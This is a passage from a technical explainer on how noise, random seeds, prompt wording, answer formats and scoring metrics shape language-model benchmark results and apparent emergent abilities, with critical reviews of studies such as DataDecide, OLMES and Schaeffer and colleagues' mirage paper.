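To test whether the signal-to-noise ratio is useful, Heineman and colleagues used the 25 training collections of *DataDecide*. For each of the 300 pairs of collections, they checked whether the collection whose small model scored higher also produced the better 1-billion-parameter model. The share of pairs for which it did is the decision accuracy, which would be 50% for random guessing. Across benchmarks, decision accuracy had a correlation of 0.79 with the signal-to-noise ratio but little correlation with signal alone or noise alone.

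The figure of 0.79 is probably a little high, because the researchers tried about 20 measures of spread and kept the one that correlated best. But several others did nearly as well, so the finding doesn't depend on that choice. The gap between the highest and lowest scores also tends to widen with more models, so ratios are comparable only for similar groups of models.

Noise also limits how accurately a larger model's score can be forecast. Heineman and colleagues fitted scaling laws to small models and used them to predict the results of a 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. Prediction errors tended to be larger on benchmarks where the large model's scores varied more across its last 30 checkpoints, with a correlation of 0.65. *Signal and Noise*, a summary from their institute, Ai2, gives an error below 0.1% for HellaSwag and 15.7% for the programming benchmark MBPP, although the paper's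 own table gives 0.4% and 11.6%. When a forecast's error is smaller than the typical difference between checkpoints, its accuracy is partly luck.

The ratio changes with model size, so a benchmark can distinguish between models more reliably at some sizes than at others. On MATH 500, a 500-problem selection from a mathematics benchmark, the ratio was 0.9 for models with about 1.5 billion parameters and 4.5 at 7 billion. A ratio below 1 means the gap between the best and worst models is smaller than the standard deviation of a single model's checkpoints. On SocialIQA, it fell from 8.7 at 1.5 billion parameters to 2.0 at 32 billion, because the strongest models' scores were close together.

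### Reducing the noise

The remedy that takes the least compute is to average a model's scores over its last few checkpoints instead of using only the final one. For the average score over all 30 benchmarks, this raised decision accuracy from 68.9% to 71.3%, or about seven more correct choices out of 300. Heineman and colleagues write that decision accuracy improved on all but two benchmarks. In their table of selected results, however, it fell slightly on five, including MMLU-Pro (from 90.0% to 89.3%), and did not change on any of the mathematics and programming tests.

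Averaging reduced the error of scaling-law forecasts on 20 of the 30 benchmarks. On GSM8K the error fell from 7.5 to 3.9 percentage points, but on HumanEval it rose from 7.7 to 8.9, and on one variant of GSM8K it rose from 27 to 84. Averaging removes fluctuations within a run, but it can't correct a formula that fits badly or remove effects of the run's seed that all of the late checkpoints share.

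Averaging results over several checkpoints can reveal a difference that is uncertain from a single checkpoint. Wang compared two training methods task by task on SWE-bench Verified. The difference was 1.7 standard errors with one answer per task and 3.5 after averaging over five consecutive checkpoints. Because each checkpoint produced its own answers, averaging also reduced the noise from sampling.

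Another remedy is to drop the noisiest parts of a benchmark. Heineman and colleagues ranked MMLU's 57 subjects by signal-to-noise ratio and found that the best 16 had a higher ratio together than all 57. Using only those 16 raised decision accuracy by 2.6 points, and keeping only six topics from AutoBencher raised it by 5 points. They suggest that a low ratio may indicate faulty questions, because ten of the 20 subjects with errors in at least 5% of their questions were also among the 20 with the lowest ratios. This evidence is weak, since about seven would be there by chance.

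They tested the filter on only these two benchmarks, and apparently used models from the same collection to choose and evaluate the subsets, so the gain could be smaller for new models. A score on only 16 subjects also no longer measures what MMLU was meant to measure. That may be acceptable for choosing training data, but it is harder to justify when making claims about general knowledge.

The largest improvements came from replacing right-or-wrong scores with bits per byte, which is the negative base-2 log-probability of the correct answer divided by the answer's length in bytes. Even when a small model solves almost no GSM8K problems, the probability it assigns to the correct solutions can vary. This table shows some of Heineman and colleagues' results. Each column gives the usual metric first and bits per byte second. SQuAD consists of questions about short texts, and BIG-Bench Hard is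 a selection of difficult tasks from BIG-Bench.

| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise ratio | Decision accuracy | Error in predicting the 13B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1.2 → 7.0 | 46.0% → 76.7% | 38.6% → 5.9% |
| MBPP | 2.0 → 41.8 | 68.3% → 95.3% | 23.6% → 1.0% |
| HellaSwag | 11.8 → 14.9 | 74.3% → 95.3% | 1.4% → 1.0% |
| SQuAD | 23.8 → 29.0 | 59.7% → 61.7% | 7.6% → 27.8% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 3.6 → 2.5 | 64.7% → 55.0% | 67.1% → 12.9% |

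With the usual metric, choosing training data by the GSM8K scores of 150-million-parameter models was slightly less accurate than chance. Switching to bits per byte raised decision accuracy on 90% of the benchmarks and lowered prediction error on 73%. Bits per byte did worse by two of the three measures on BIG-Bench Hard, and the prediction error on SQuAD more than tripled. Part of that increase arises because the 13-billion-parameter model scores only about 0.15 bits per byte on SQuAD's answers, so even a small absolute error is a large percentage error.

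Decision accuracy uses the same metric for the small and the large models, so the 76.7% on GSM8K measures how well bits per byte in small models predicts bits per byte in larger ones. A developer who wants the large model to solve more problems still needs to know how closely bits per byte tracks the number of correct answers.

### Runs that fall into two groups

For some skills, scores from different seeds form two separate groups rather than scattering around a typical value, so a standard deviation doesn't describe them well. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, using 200 seeds at each model size. At the smallest size, every run failed. At many larger sizes, some runs did well and others poorly, with few in between.

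As the models grew, the share of successful runs and the average accuracy of those runs both rose fairly gradually, but the most common result jumped from low to high at one size. Anyone who trains only one model per size will usually see a result close to the most common one, and may mistake the jump for a threshold below which a model cannot learn the skill.

Suppose that 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90% of training runs succeed at five increasing model sizes, and that a developer trains a family of five models, one at each size. The first success comes at the second size in 27% of such families, at the third in 32% and at the fourth in 22%. The curve will therefore show a jump, but luck largely determines the size at which it appears. In about 41% of families, a model fails even though a smaller one succeeded, so the curve also dips. Using the same seed number at every size doesn't help, because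 it produces unrelated starting weights in networks of different sizes.

Zhao and colleagues found one change that was abrupt even across all the seeds. Successful runs first appeared at three layers in one series of networks, and at two attention heads per layer in another. (An attention head is a component that selects which earlier tokens to use.) The researchers interpret these thresholds as the minimum capacity for the skill. The most common result jumped only at a larger size, so a developer with one run per size would probably overestimate the size the skill requires.

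Scoring the models by their loss on the correct answers instead of by exact match still produced two groups, so the metric did not create them. Two groups also appeared in a test of English grammar in which models turned statements into questions. Three-layer models scored around 70%. Most six-layer models reached 100%, but some scored close to 0% because they had learned the wrong rule and applied it consistently. Comparing one of those six-layer runs with a three-layer model would make it look as if larger models do worse, which is called inverse scaling.

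Training a large language model 80 times would cost too much, so for MMLU Zhao and colleagues instead took two finished models from the Qwen2.5 family, reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, and continued training on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the mixture, the runs of the 0.5-billion-parameter model split into one group scoring near 0% and another scoring at or above the 25% expected from guessing. All 80 runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored around 25% or higher.

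The reset experiment is weaker evidence than the addition experiment. The resets disturb only part of a trained network, and the runs near 0% failed to produce a valid answer letter, so their scores are a poor measure of their knowledge. The experiment still suggests that relearning an answer format can succeed or fail by chance in a real language model. It doesn't show how often complete training runs of large models split in this way.

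*PolyPythias* (2025) adds training runs from scratch for small language models in the Pythia family, making ten seeds available at each of five sizes. It compares benchmark scores and the models' internal workings across seeds, and concludes that training is largely stable, with some exceptions. Seeds that agree on most benchmarks can still split into two groups, those that learn a particular skill and those that don't, when models of their size are only just able to learn it.

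Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found such a skill, continuing a repeated sequence of numbers, in Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters, again with ten seeds per size. At the smaller sizes some seeds never learned it, while all ten did at 160 and at 410 million parameters. The larger models learned it earlier on average, but the timing varied between seeds, and the probability of the correct token rose sharply from one checkpoint to the next. If training had stopped sooner, fewer seeds would have passed, so the size at which the skill seems to appear depends on the checkpoint as well as the seed. The main analysis used a single example per task, which is enough to show when one model learned the skill but gives little evidence of how a full benchmark would behave.

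A few extra seeds may not reveal that a model learns a skill only in some training runs. If 80% of runs succeed at a given size, there is a 51% chance that three runs with different seeds will all succeed. With ten runs, that chance falls to 11%.

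## Prompt wording and answer format

Adding questions or seeds does not correct for a badly chosen prompt. Evaluators usually use one prompt and one way of reading the answers for every model in a family. If the small models can't follow the answer format, the curve of scores against model size partly shows the size at which models learn the format, rather than the ability being tested.

### One question in two forms

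Evaluators ask a model multiple-choice questions in two main ways. The example below adapts an ARC Easy question that *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) uses to explain the difference.

| | Letter form | Full-text form |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Question: What is the Earth's core mostly made of? A. quartz B. basalt C. iron D. magma. Answer: | Question: What is the Earth's core mostly made of? Answer: |
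| The evaluator compares the probabilities of | "A", "B", "C" and "D" | "quartz", "basalt", "iron" and "magma" |
| Correct answer | "C" | "iron" |

After the full-text prompt, a small model might give "iron" a probability of 0.20 and each of the other materials less than 0.10, which counts as a correct answer. After the letter prompt, the same model might spread its probability almost evenly over the four letters, or favour A regardless of the question.

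The full-text form has a complication of its own. Each extra token multiplies the probability of an answer by another number below 1, so long options tend to lose to short ones. Evaluators correct for this by dividing the log-probability by the number of tokens or characters, or by measuring how much the question raises the probability of the answer a:

ln P(a | question) − ln P(a | "Answer:")

The choice of correction can change a score substantially. On OpenBookQA, a set of 500 science questions with a chance level of 25%, the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model scored 20.2% with no correction, 28.6% after division by the number of characters, and 40.4% with the formula above.

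### How a flat curve turns into a jump

To answer with a letter, a model has to identify the right option, match it to its letter, and give that letter a higher probability than the others. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2022) calls the link between option and letter symbol binding, and measures it by how consistently a model picks the same option when the order changes. A model without symbol binding may have learned that the Earth's core is iron but still not favor the letter next to "iron". Its score on four-option questions stays near 25% however much geology it learns. Once it can link options to letters, its score jumps to roughly the share of questions whose answers it has learned.

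Suppose four models of increasing size would score 45, 55, 65 and 75% in the full-text form, but only the two largest can link options to letters. If the letter form is otherwise no harder, the four models score 25, 25, 65 and 75% on it. The score jumps by 40 points between the second and third models, although the full-text score rises by only 10 points at each step.

In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) built a test that isolates this skill. Each prompt states the answer, such as that corn is yellow, and then asks for the colour of corn with four colours as options. Every model they tested could copy the colour word without error, so any mistakes in answering by letter came from the format. The accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model rose from near chance to near 100% between 80,000 and 100,000 training steps. Some checkpoints that had mastered the format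 still did poorly on harder tests. In the chat version of the model, a single attention head was mostly responsible for selecting the letter. A skill that depends on such a small part of the network could plausibly appear abruptly, like the sequence-copying skill that Baherwani and colleagues studied.

The same thing happens on MMLU. Gu and colleagues found that another 7-billion-parameter OLMo model's letter scores stayed at chance until about 400 billion training tokens, while its full-text scores were already rising. The letter scores later overtook them. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024) reports a sudden jump in letter scores at around 800 billion tokens for a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained from scratch. The jump appeared with both continuous metrics and right-or-wrong scoring. The full-text format can reveal knowledge that the model has not yet linked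 to the letters, which a continuous metric applied to letter answers cannot.

Some of the results that Gu and colleagues collected for 15 models show how this affects the curve of scores across model sizes. All scores are percentages.

| Model | ARC Easy, letter | ARC Easy, full text | ARC Challenge, letter | ARC Challenge, full text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 24.0 | 63.4 | 24.1 | 31.4 |
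| Pythia 6.7B | 24.9 | 72.6 | 26.6 | 44.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 70.6 | 84.0 | 52.6 | 54.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 85.0 | 85.9 | 67.3 | 56.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 92.4 | 86.6 | 79.3 | 57.1 |
| Llama 3 70B | 97.7 | 89.6 | 93.7 | 69.0 |

On ARC Easy, the larger Pythia model scores 9 points higher than the smaller one in the full-text form, but almost no higher in the letter form. On ARC Challenge, Llama 2 13B scores 15 points higher than Llama 2 7B in the letter form and 2 points higher in the full-text form. An evaluator could therefore report either a steep rise or a plateau from the same two models and the same questions.

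Factors other than size also affect when a model learns the format. StableLM2, with 1.6 billion parameters, scored 69.6% on ARC Easy in the letter form, while Falcon 7B scored 25.3%. In the full-text form, Falcon led by 80.6% to 75.3%. Two versions of OLMo 7B scored 27.0% and 83.6% in the letter form but differed by less than 3 points in the full-text form.

This probably explains part of the jump in MMLU scores that Wei and colleagues found between 10 and 70 billion parameters. Evaluators almost always use MMLU in the letter form, so questions on every subject share that requirement. The threshold has since fallen well below 10 billion parameters. Gu and colleagues measured 45.3% on letter-form MMLU for Qwen2 0.5B, which has half a billion parameters. Training data may account for some of the shift, since *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) cites evidence that adding multiple-choice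 questions to training raises MMLU scores without improving performance on tasks in other formats. In the paper's own comparison of models, letter-form MMLU scores had a much less linear relationship with text compression, which is closely related to test loss, than full-text scores did.

### Reporting the better of the two forms

Gu and colleagues' OLMES standard fixes the wording, the length correction and five hand-picked worked examples for each of ten benchmarks. It requires the evaluator to run every model in both answer formats and report the higher score. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) follows this standard.

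Without such a standard, a curve assembled from published scores may mix incompatible tests. Published ARC Challenge scores for Llama 2 7B range from 43.2% to 53.7%. On one leaderboard that used the full-text form, Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B scored 59.4% and 60.2%, which looks like a tie. Meta's own letter-form results were 67.6% and 78.6%. (The first version of the paper on U-shaped scaling raised a similar problem, because its prompts differed from those of the original contest.)

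Taking the higher score makes comparisons between weak and strong models fairer, but it can put a bend in the curve where a model family switches from one form to the other. Under OLMES, Llama 2 rises by 13 points on ARC Challenge between 7 and 13 billion parameters because the smaller model is scored on the full-text form and the larger one on the letter form. Studying the shape of the curve therefore requires plotting each form separately. Taking the higher of two noisy scores also adds a small upward bias when the scores are close. For a model with a true accuracy of 50% on both forms of a 500-question test, the bias would be about 1.3 points if the errors were independent, and it is smaller in practice because both forms use the same questions.

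Using only the full-text form would distort scores in other ways. It can't handle an option such as "none of the above", and it understates strong models' ability. Llama 3 70B gets 31% of ARC Challenge wrong in this form and 6.3% in the letter form, so a plateau in full-text scores may also come from the form. But on HellaSwag and WinoGrande, where the options are natural continuations of a text, even the strongest model did slightly better in the full-text form. *Models Know Models Best* (2026) also finds that the letter form works better for some tasks and the full-text form for others.

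### Changes that should not matter

Even after choosing a form, the evaluator has to decide on details such as spacing, punctuation and the order of the options. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed the formatting of few-shot prompts without changing the meaning, and found differences in accuracy of up to 76 percentage points for Llama 2 13B. That figure is the most extreme result of a search for large differences, so it is a poor guide to the effect of a typical change. A format's effect on one model also correlated only weakly with its effect on another, which is more worrying for comparisons across sizes. Giving every model the same prompt may therefore not reduce the error in a comparison the way giving them the same questions does.

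Gu and colleagues found much smaller effects when they kept to ordinary formatting. In one version of the prompt, they replaced the full stop after each option letter with a bracket, added a blank line and changed "Answer" to "Correct answer". In another they swapped three of the five worked examples, and in a third they made all of these changes. For five models on three benchmarks, no model's scores differed by more than 2.8 points across the four versions, including the original. The models' order changed only on ARC Easy, where Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2 2B had been 0.3 points apart.

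Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from the scoring. They tested seven models from 2024 and 2025 with 12 prompt templates on six benchmarks. When they scored ARC Challenge by the probabilities of the answer options, Gemma 2 9B's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When the model instead wrote its answer and a judge model graded it, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. A model can evidently give the right answer in a form that a rigid scoring rule misses.

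The scoring method also affected the ranking of the models. With probability scoring, changing the option labels from letters to numbers reversed the order of four open models on ARC Challenge. The average rank correlation for these models across all pairs of templates was 0.30 with probability scoring and 0.92 with the judge. On GPQA Diamond, a harder science test, using the judge raised the correlation only from 0.15 to 0.50. Rank correlations based on four models are crude, but the GPQA result suggests that a judge does not always produce a stable order. On MATH, where a program checked whether two expressions were equivalent, the correlation was 0.96 without a judge.

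Individual answers remained less stable than the averages. Human raters checked answers to 50 questions from each benchmark. All 12 templates led to the same verdict on 73% of these questions, but on only 52% of those from GPQA Diamond. Differences on the remaining questions partly cancel out in the average, but they cancel less when there are fewer questions, so prompt wording probably adds more noise to a small benchmark.

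The order of the options matters most when a model is uncertain. *The Base-Rate Effect on LLM Benchmark Performance* (Moore, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) found that models' general tendency to choose certain answer letters affected their MMLU scores. If A is correct for 12 of the 30 questions on a short test, a model that always picks A scores 40%. Wiegreffe and colleagues avoid this by asking each question four times, with the right answer in a different position each time, so a model that always picks A scores exactly 25%. Gu and colleagues considered a similar procedure for OLMES but decided that the gain did not justify the extra computation.

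### Does sensitivity shrink with size?

Within a model series, sensitivity to the prompt apparently falls as models grow. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) reports a systematic decline on MMLU. Chat models were also less sensitive than their base models, and adding one worked example to the prompt reduced sensitivity substantially.

However, Sclar and colleagues found that sensitivity to the prompt remained after increasing the model size, adding worked examples or using chat models. The effects of the small changes that Gu and colleagues tested also show no clear trend with model size. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, Pythia 1B's scores varied by 0.4 points and Llama 3 8B's by 2.1. The worst wording can also still lower scores sharply when typical results improve. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) describes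 earlier results from RobustAlpacaEval, a benchmark of reworded instructions, on which even strong open models did substantially worse with the least favourable wording.

If sensitivity to prompt wording generally falls with model size, prompt noise is greatest in the small models that developers use for forecasts. Rankings seem fairly stable when the scoring accepts any correct answer and the models' scores are far apart. But in Hua and colleagues' judged results on ARC Challenge, Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 8B were only 0.9 points apart, and changing the template moved each score by about 1 point, so one prompt is not enough to rank them.

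### Prompts that favour one model size

A fixed prompt can also shift the whole curve in one direction, for example when answers have a length limit. Suppose a small model would solve 70% of a set of problems without the limit and a larger one 78%, but the larger model writes longer solutions. If the limit cuts off 2% of the small model's answers and 15% of the larger model's before they reach a result, regardless of difficulty, the scores become 68.6% and 66.3%, and the larger model appears worse.

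Answer extraction can have the same effect. A program that looks for a letter in the last sentence, or a number after an equals sign, marks an answer wrong if it cannot find one. Models of different sizes may phrase their answers differently, so the share of missed answers can vary with size.

Chat formatting is another source of bias. Developers train chat models on conversations in which special markers separate the user's messages from the model's replies, while base models just continue a text. Given a bare "Question" and "Answer" prompt, a chat model may write an explanation, and a base model may continue with invented questions. Gu and colleagues found that prompts asking for step-by-step reasoning raised MMLU scores for chat models such as Llama 3.1 8B Instruct but slightly lowered them for base models. If the small models in a comparison are base models and the large ones are chat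 models, an effect of format will look like an effect of size.

### Do large models fail because they write too much?

In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, Hakim (2026) claims that ordinary prompts hide the abilities of large models. Hakim tested 31 models with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters on 1,485 problems from five benchmarks. On 115 of the problems (7.7%), models with up to 10 billion parameters did better on average than models with at least 70 billion. The mean gap on these problems was 28.4 percentage points, and the reported effect size was 1.34 standard deviations.

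Hakim then gave these 115 problems to three small and four large models, with and without an instruction to be brief, which set a 50-word limit for mathematics problems. With the instruction, the large models' typical answers shrank from 197 tokens to 78, and their accuracy rose from 40.2% to 66.5%. The small models' accuracy fell from 84.4% to 81.3%, so the gap narrowed from 44.2 to 14.8 points. On the selected problems from GSM8K and MMLU's science and mathematics subjects, the large models overtook the small ones. Asking for the answer alone narrowed the overall gap further, to 7.8 points, but both groups were less accurate than with brief answers.

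The effect size of 1.34 is inflated because Hakim selected the problems and measured the gap on the same answers. A problem entered the set only if the small models beat the large ones by more than 5 points. This rule guarantees that all 115 gaps favour small models, which Hakim cites as a sign of a systematic effect. The gap on any one problem also has a standard error of about 22 points, if half of the models answer correctly and their answers are independent. That figure uses the 10 small and 11 large models reported in the paper's text. The paper's list of models instead contains 19 small and 4 large ones, which raises the standard error to about 28 points, as large as the average gap. Some of the 115 problems may show a real disadvantage for large models, but the study cannot show how many, because the selection rule would also produce such a set by chance alone.

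The same selection affects the brevity experiment. The models always chose the most probable token, so for at least five of the seven models, the answers without the brevity instruction should match those that Hakim used to pick the problems. A new prompt produces new answers, so some of the gap would probably close even if the change in wording had nothing to do with length. Hakim acknowledges that the chosen large models already had an unusually wide gap, and calls the 67% reduction an upper bound. Two of the four large models, with 32 and 67 billion parameters, fall below the study's threshold for a large model.

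The instruction to be brief also changed the answer format on three of the benchmarks. The ordinary prompt did not ask for a letter, while the brief prompt asked for "just the letter" and one sentence of explanation. The extraction program marked an answer as wrong if it found no recognisable choice, so the brief prompt may have made correct answers easier to find. Results on BoolQ fit this explanation. Its ordinary prompt already asked for only "Yes" or "No", and the gap was almost the same with the brief prompt (24.3 points) as with the ordinary one (23.5). Hakim suggests instead that reading questions need longer reasoning. A manual check of 200 random responses found that extraction was 98.5% accurate, but only about 15 of those responses would have come from the 115 selected problems.

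GSM8K is better evidence for an effect of length, because neither prompt asked for a letter. The gap on GSM8K went from 13.1 points in favour of the small models to 7.7 points in favour of the large ones. But the comparison used only 13 problems, and the second gap is less than one standard error even if all the answers were independent. The 512-token limit may also have cut off some of the longer solutions.

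The experiment shows that a prompt can help one group of models much more than another on a chosen set of problems. To find out whether brevity is the reason, a researcher could use half the models to select the problems, then test the other half on them with two prompts, one that asks for brief answers and one that asks for the same answer format without limiting length.

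## Metrics that turn gradual gains into sudden jumps

Two evaluators can collect identical answers from the same models to the same questions and still draw curves with different shapes because they score the answers differently. One curve may stay flat and then jump, while the other rises steadily. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many reported cases of emergence arise in this way.

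### From a smooth loss to a jump in exact match

Assume that within a model family the loss per token on the correct answers falls as a power law in the number of parameters N:

ℓ(N) = (N/c)^α, with c > 0 and α < 0

Since the loss is a negative log-probability, the probability of getting one token right is

p(N) = exp(−ℓ(N)) = exp(−(N/c)^α)

This probability rises smoothly towards 1 as N grows. Now suppose that the answer has L tokens, such as the digits of a sum, and that the evaluator uses exact match, which gives credit only if the whole answer string is correct. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, then

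exact match ≈ p(N)^L = exp(−L·(N/c)^α)

Token edit distance gives partial credit by counting the token insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the model's answer into the correct one. For an answer of L tokens, each correct with probability p, the average distance is about L(1 − p) if we ignore insertions and deletions, so it falls linearly as p rises.

| Accuracy per token, p | Loss per token (nats) | Wrong tokens out of 5 | Exact match, 5 tokens | Exact match, 20 tokens |
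|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 2.5 | 3% | 0.0001% |
| 0.70 | 0.36 | 1.5 | 17% | 0.08% |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 1.0 | 33% | 1.2% |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.5 | 59% | 12% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 77% | 36% |

The loss falls by roughly half from each row to the next, about what a power law gives when model size grows by a constant factor. With 20-token answers, the first three models would all score zero on a 50-question test more often than not, even though accuracy per token rises from 0.5 to 0.8 across them.

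Scoring by edit distance also provides more information from a small test. If a model with p = 0.5 answers 100 questions with five-token answers, its expected exact-match score is 3.1%, with a standard error of 1.7 points. The 500 tokens in those answers give an estimate of p with a standard error of 2.2 points. Raising that estimate to the fifth power gives the exact-match rate with a standard error of only 0.7 points, if the tokens are independent.

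### How much of a jump this explains

In this model, a longer answer moves the rise in accuracy to larger models without making it steeper, because the steepness depends only on α, the rate at which the loss falls. Multiplying (N/c)^α by L is the same as replacing c with c·L^(−1/α), so on the usual logarithmic axis of model size, the exact-match curve is the single-token curve shifted to the right. It looks more sudden because the shift puts the long flat stretch near zero within the plotted range.

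The formula can be checked against real scores. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) cites GPT-3 accuracies on three-digit addition of 1% with 6 billion parameters, 8% with 13 billion and 80% with 175 billion. In the formula, −ln(exact match) equals L·ℓ(N), which falls by a factor of 11 between the two larger models, from 2.5 to 0.22, while the parameter count grows by a factor of 13. To match this drop, the power law would need an exponent of about −0.93.

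The loss on general text falls much more slowly. With Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of −0.076, the largest model would have scored only 13%. With −0.35, the exponent for the avoidable part of the loss in the corrected Chinchilla formula, it would have scored 36%. Exact match can explain why the smaller models' progress barely showed in their scores, but the loss on arithmetic answers must also have fallen far faster than the loss on ordinary text. A smooth scaling law for general text is therefore weak evidence that a particular skill improves slowly. This doesn't contradict Schaeffer and colleagues, who use the power law only as an illustration.

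### When errors are not independent

Schaeffer and colleagues say in a footnote that the independence assumption is false, but defend it as an approximation that reproduces the shape of published curves. The effect of this false assumption depends on where the errors occur.

Suppose a model gets 80% of tokens right on five-token answers. If the errors are independent, it gets 33% of the answers right. If all the wrong tokens are in the same 20% of answers, exact match is 80%, the same as per-token accuracy. A mixture of easy and hard questions lies between these extremes. For example, if per-token accuracy is 98% on half of the questions and 62% on the other half, the average is still 80% but exact match is 50%. The independence formula therefore exaggerates how far exact match falls below per-token accuracy when errors cluster.

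It can also be too optimistic if an evaluator measures p at the start of an answer and assumes it stays constant. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words with a number for each. Each turn named one word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. Nearly all the models made almost no mistakes in the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. According to the calculation in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a constant accuracy of 99% per step would have kept that chance above 50% for 68 steps.

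Sinha and colleagues then replaced some of the totals in the conversation with wrong ones. The more wrong totals the history contained, the less accurate the model's later turns were. This effect matters less for exact match than it seems, because a model already loses all credit at its first error. But accuracy also declined when the history contained no errors, and that decline does lower exact match.

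The correction for dependence between steps varies in size. In the reasoning traces that *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) analyses, models made an error in 3.1% of steps after a correct step and in 8.9% after a wrong one. If those rates held throughout, about 3.3% of all steps would be wrong, and 53% of 20-step solutions would be free of errors. Treating the steps as independent, with the same 3.3% error rate, would predict 51%.

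Evaluators who can see a model's token probabilities can calculate its chance of producing a particular answer to a single question without assuming that token errors are independent. They multiply the probabilities of the answer's tokens, each given the correct tokens before it. The calculation becomes an approximation when they replace these products with one average p for the whole test.

### Multiple choice and the Brier score

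A one-letter answer has only one token, so p^L equals p. Multiple-choice scores can still jump when the right option becomes more probable than every wrong one. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 0.30 and the wrong options 0.32, 0.19 and 0.19. A slightly larger model gives the right option 0.33 and the wrong options 0.31, 0.18 and 0.18. The score on this question goes from 0 to 1.

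The Brier score uses all of the probabilities. For n questions it is

Brier score = (1/n) · Σ_i Σ_j (y_ij − q_ij)²

where q_ij is the probability that the model gives to option j of question i, as a share of the total for all the options, and y_ij is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. Lower is better. A perfect model scores 0, a model that spreads its probability evenly over four options scores 0.75, and one that is certain of a wrong answer every time scores 2. In the example, the Brier score improves only from 0.66 to 0.61.

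A benchmark's average score jumps only if many questions change from wrong to right at about the same model size. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) illustrates a sudden jump with a single hidden score that rises smoothly past a single threshold, but each question on a benchmark has its own threshold. Suppose that, across 100 questions, the right option's log-probability lead over its strongest rival ranges evenly from −2 to +2. If a larger model raises every lead by 0.2, only five questions change from wrong to right. If all the leads were between −0.2 and 0, the same improvement would change all 100. Many questions may be close to their thresholds at the same model size because they all depend on one skill or, as with letter answers, on one format.

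### Three tests of the explanation

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested arithmetic, the best-known case of emergence, by asking four GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters to multiply pairs of two-digit numbers and add pairs of four-digit numbers. Exact-match accuracy on answers of four or five digits stayed low and then rose sharply as the models grew. Scored by token edit distance, the same answers improved with each increase in model size. As answers got longer, exact-match accuracy fell roughly geometrically and edit distance rose roughly in proportion to length, as the formulas predict.

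They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest models scored above chance with exact match, so the zeros on shorter tests had understated the models' accuracy.

Berti and colleagues object that these plots use a logarithmic axis for accuracy, which makes a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% look gentle. They also object that Schaeffer and colleagues claimed a match with the mathematical model from appearance alone, without a statistical test. Both objections are fair, but they don't undermine the finding that small models had some ability. Schaeffer and colleagues also tested no model between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, so a single line segment covers a 26-fold increase in size, although they list testing too few large models as one cause of apparent jumps. Forecasting the 175-billion-parameter model's accuracy from the three smaller ones would have tested predictability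 more directly.

Schaeffer and colleagues next analyzed published results from BIG-Bench. If emergence is a property of tasks and models, it should appear under most reasonable metrics. They found possible emergence under at most 5 of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics. Because their formula could only identify possible emergence, they also checked cases labelled by hand by Jason Wei, who led the paper *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. Over 92% of those cases fell under two metrics, exact match and the right-or-wrong score for multiple choice.

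The 92% is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all BIG-Bench results use these two metrics. If most tasks use them, most cases of emergence would appear under them even if the metric made no difference. Changing the metric on the same task gives better evidence, and Schaeffer and colleagues did this for LaMDA. On tasks where its multiple-choice scores had jumped, its Brier scores did not. Berti and colleagues count only three tasks on which changing the metric removed the jump.

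Schaeffer and colleagues count at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families in BIG-Bench. They put the number of combinations at around a million, though these figures multiply to 88,000. With either total, a few curves would probably also look emergent by chance.

In the last test, they created jumps on purpose in computer vision, where nobody had reported emergence. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly with network size. But when they counted only the images whose error was below a fixed cutoff, the count for some cutoffs stayed near zero and then suddenly rose. They also produced a jump in networks that classified handwritten characters or digits, by giving credit only when a network classified every image in a group correctly.

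The vision experiments prove that a metric can create the appearance of emergence, but not that metrics did so in the published language results. Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* says emergence is missing in vision because researchers there don't use such harsh metrics. Yet when Schaeffer and colleagues scored single images as right or wrong, much as evaluators score multiple-choice questions, accuracy rose smoothly. The jumps appeared only when they required several correct answers at once, so scoring each item as right or wrong was not enough to make the average jump.

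### The emergence score

To search BIG-Bench automatically, Schaeffer and colleagues used a formula from the benchmark's creators. Let y_1, y_2 and so on be the scores of the models in order of increasing size:

emergence score = s · (max y − min y) / √(median of (y_i − y_(i−1))²)

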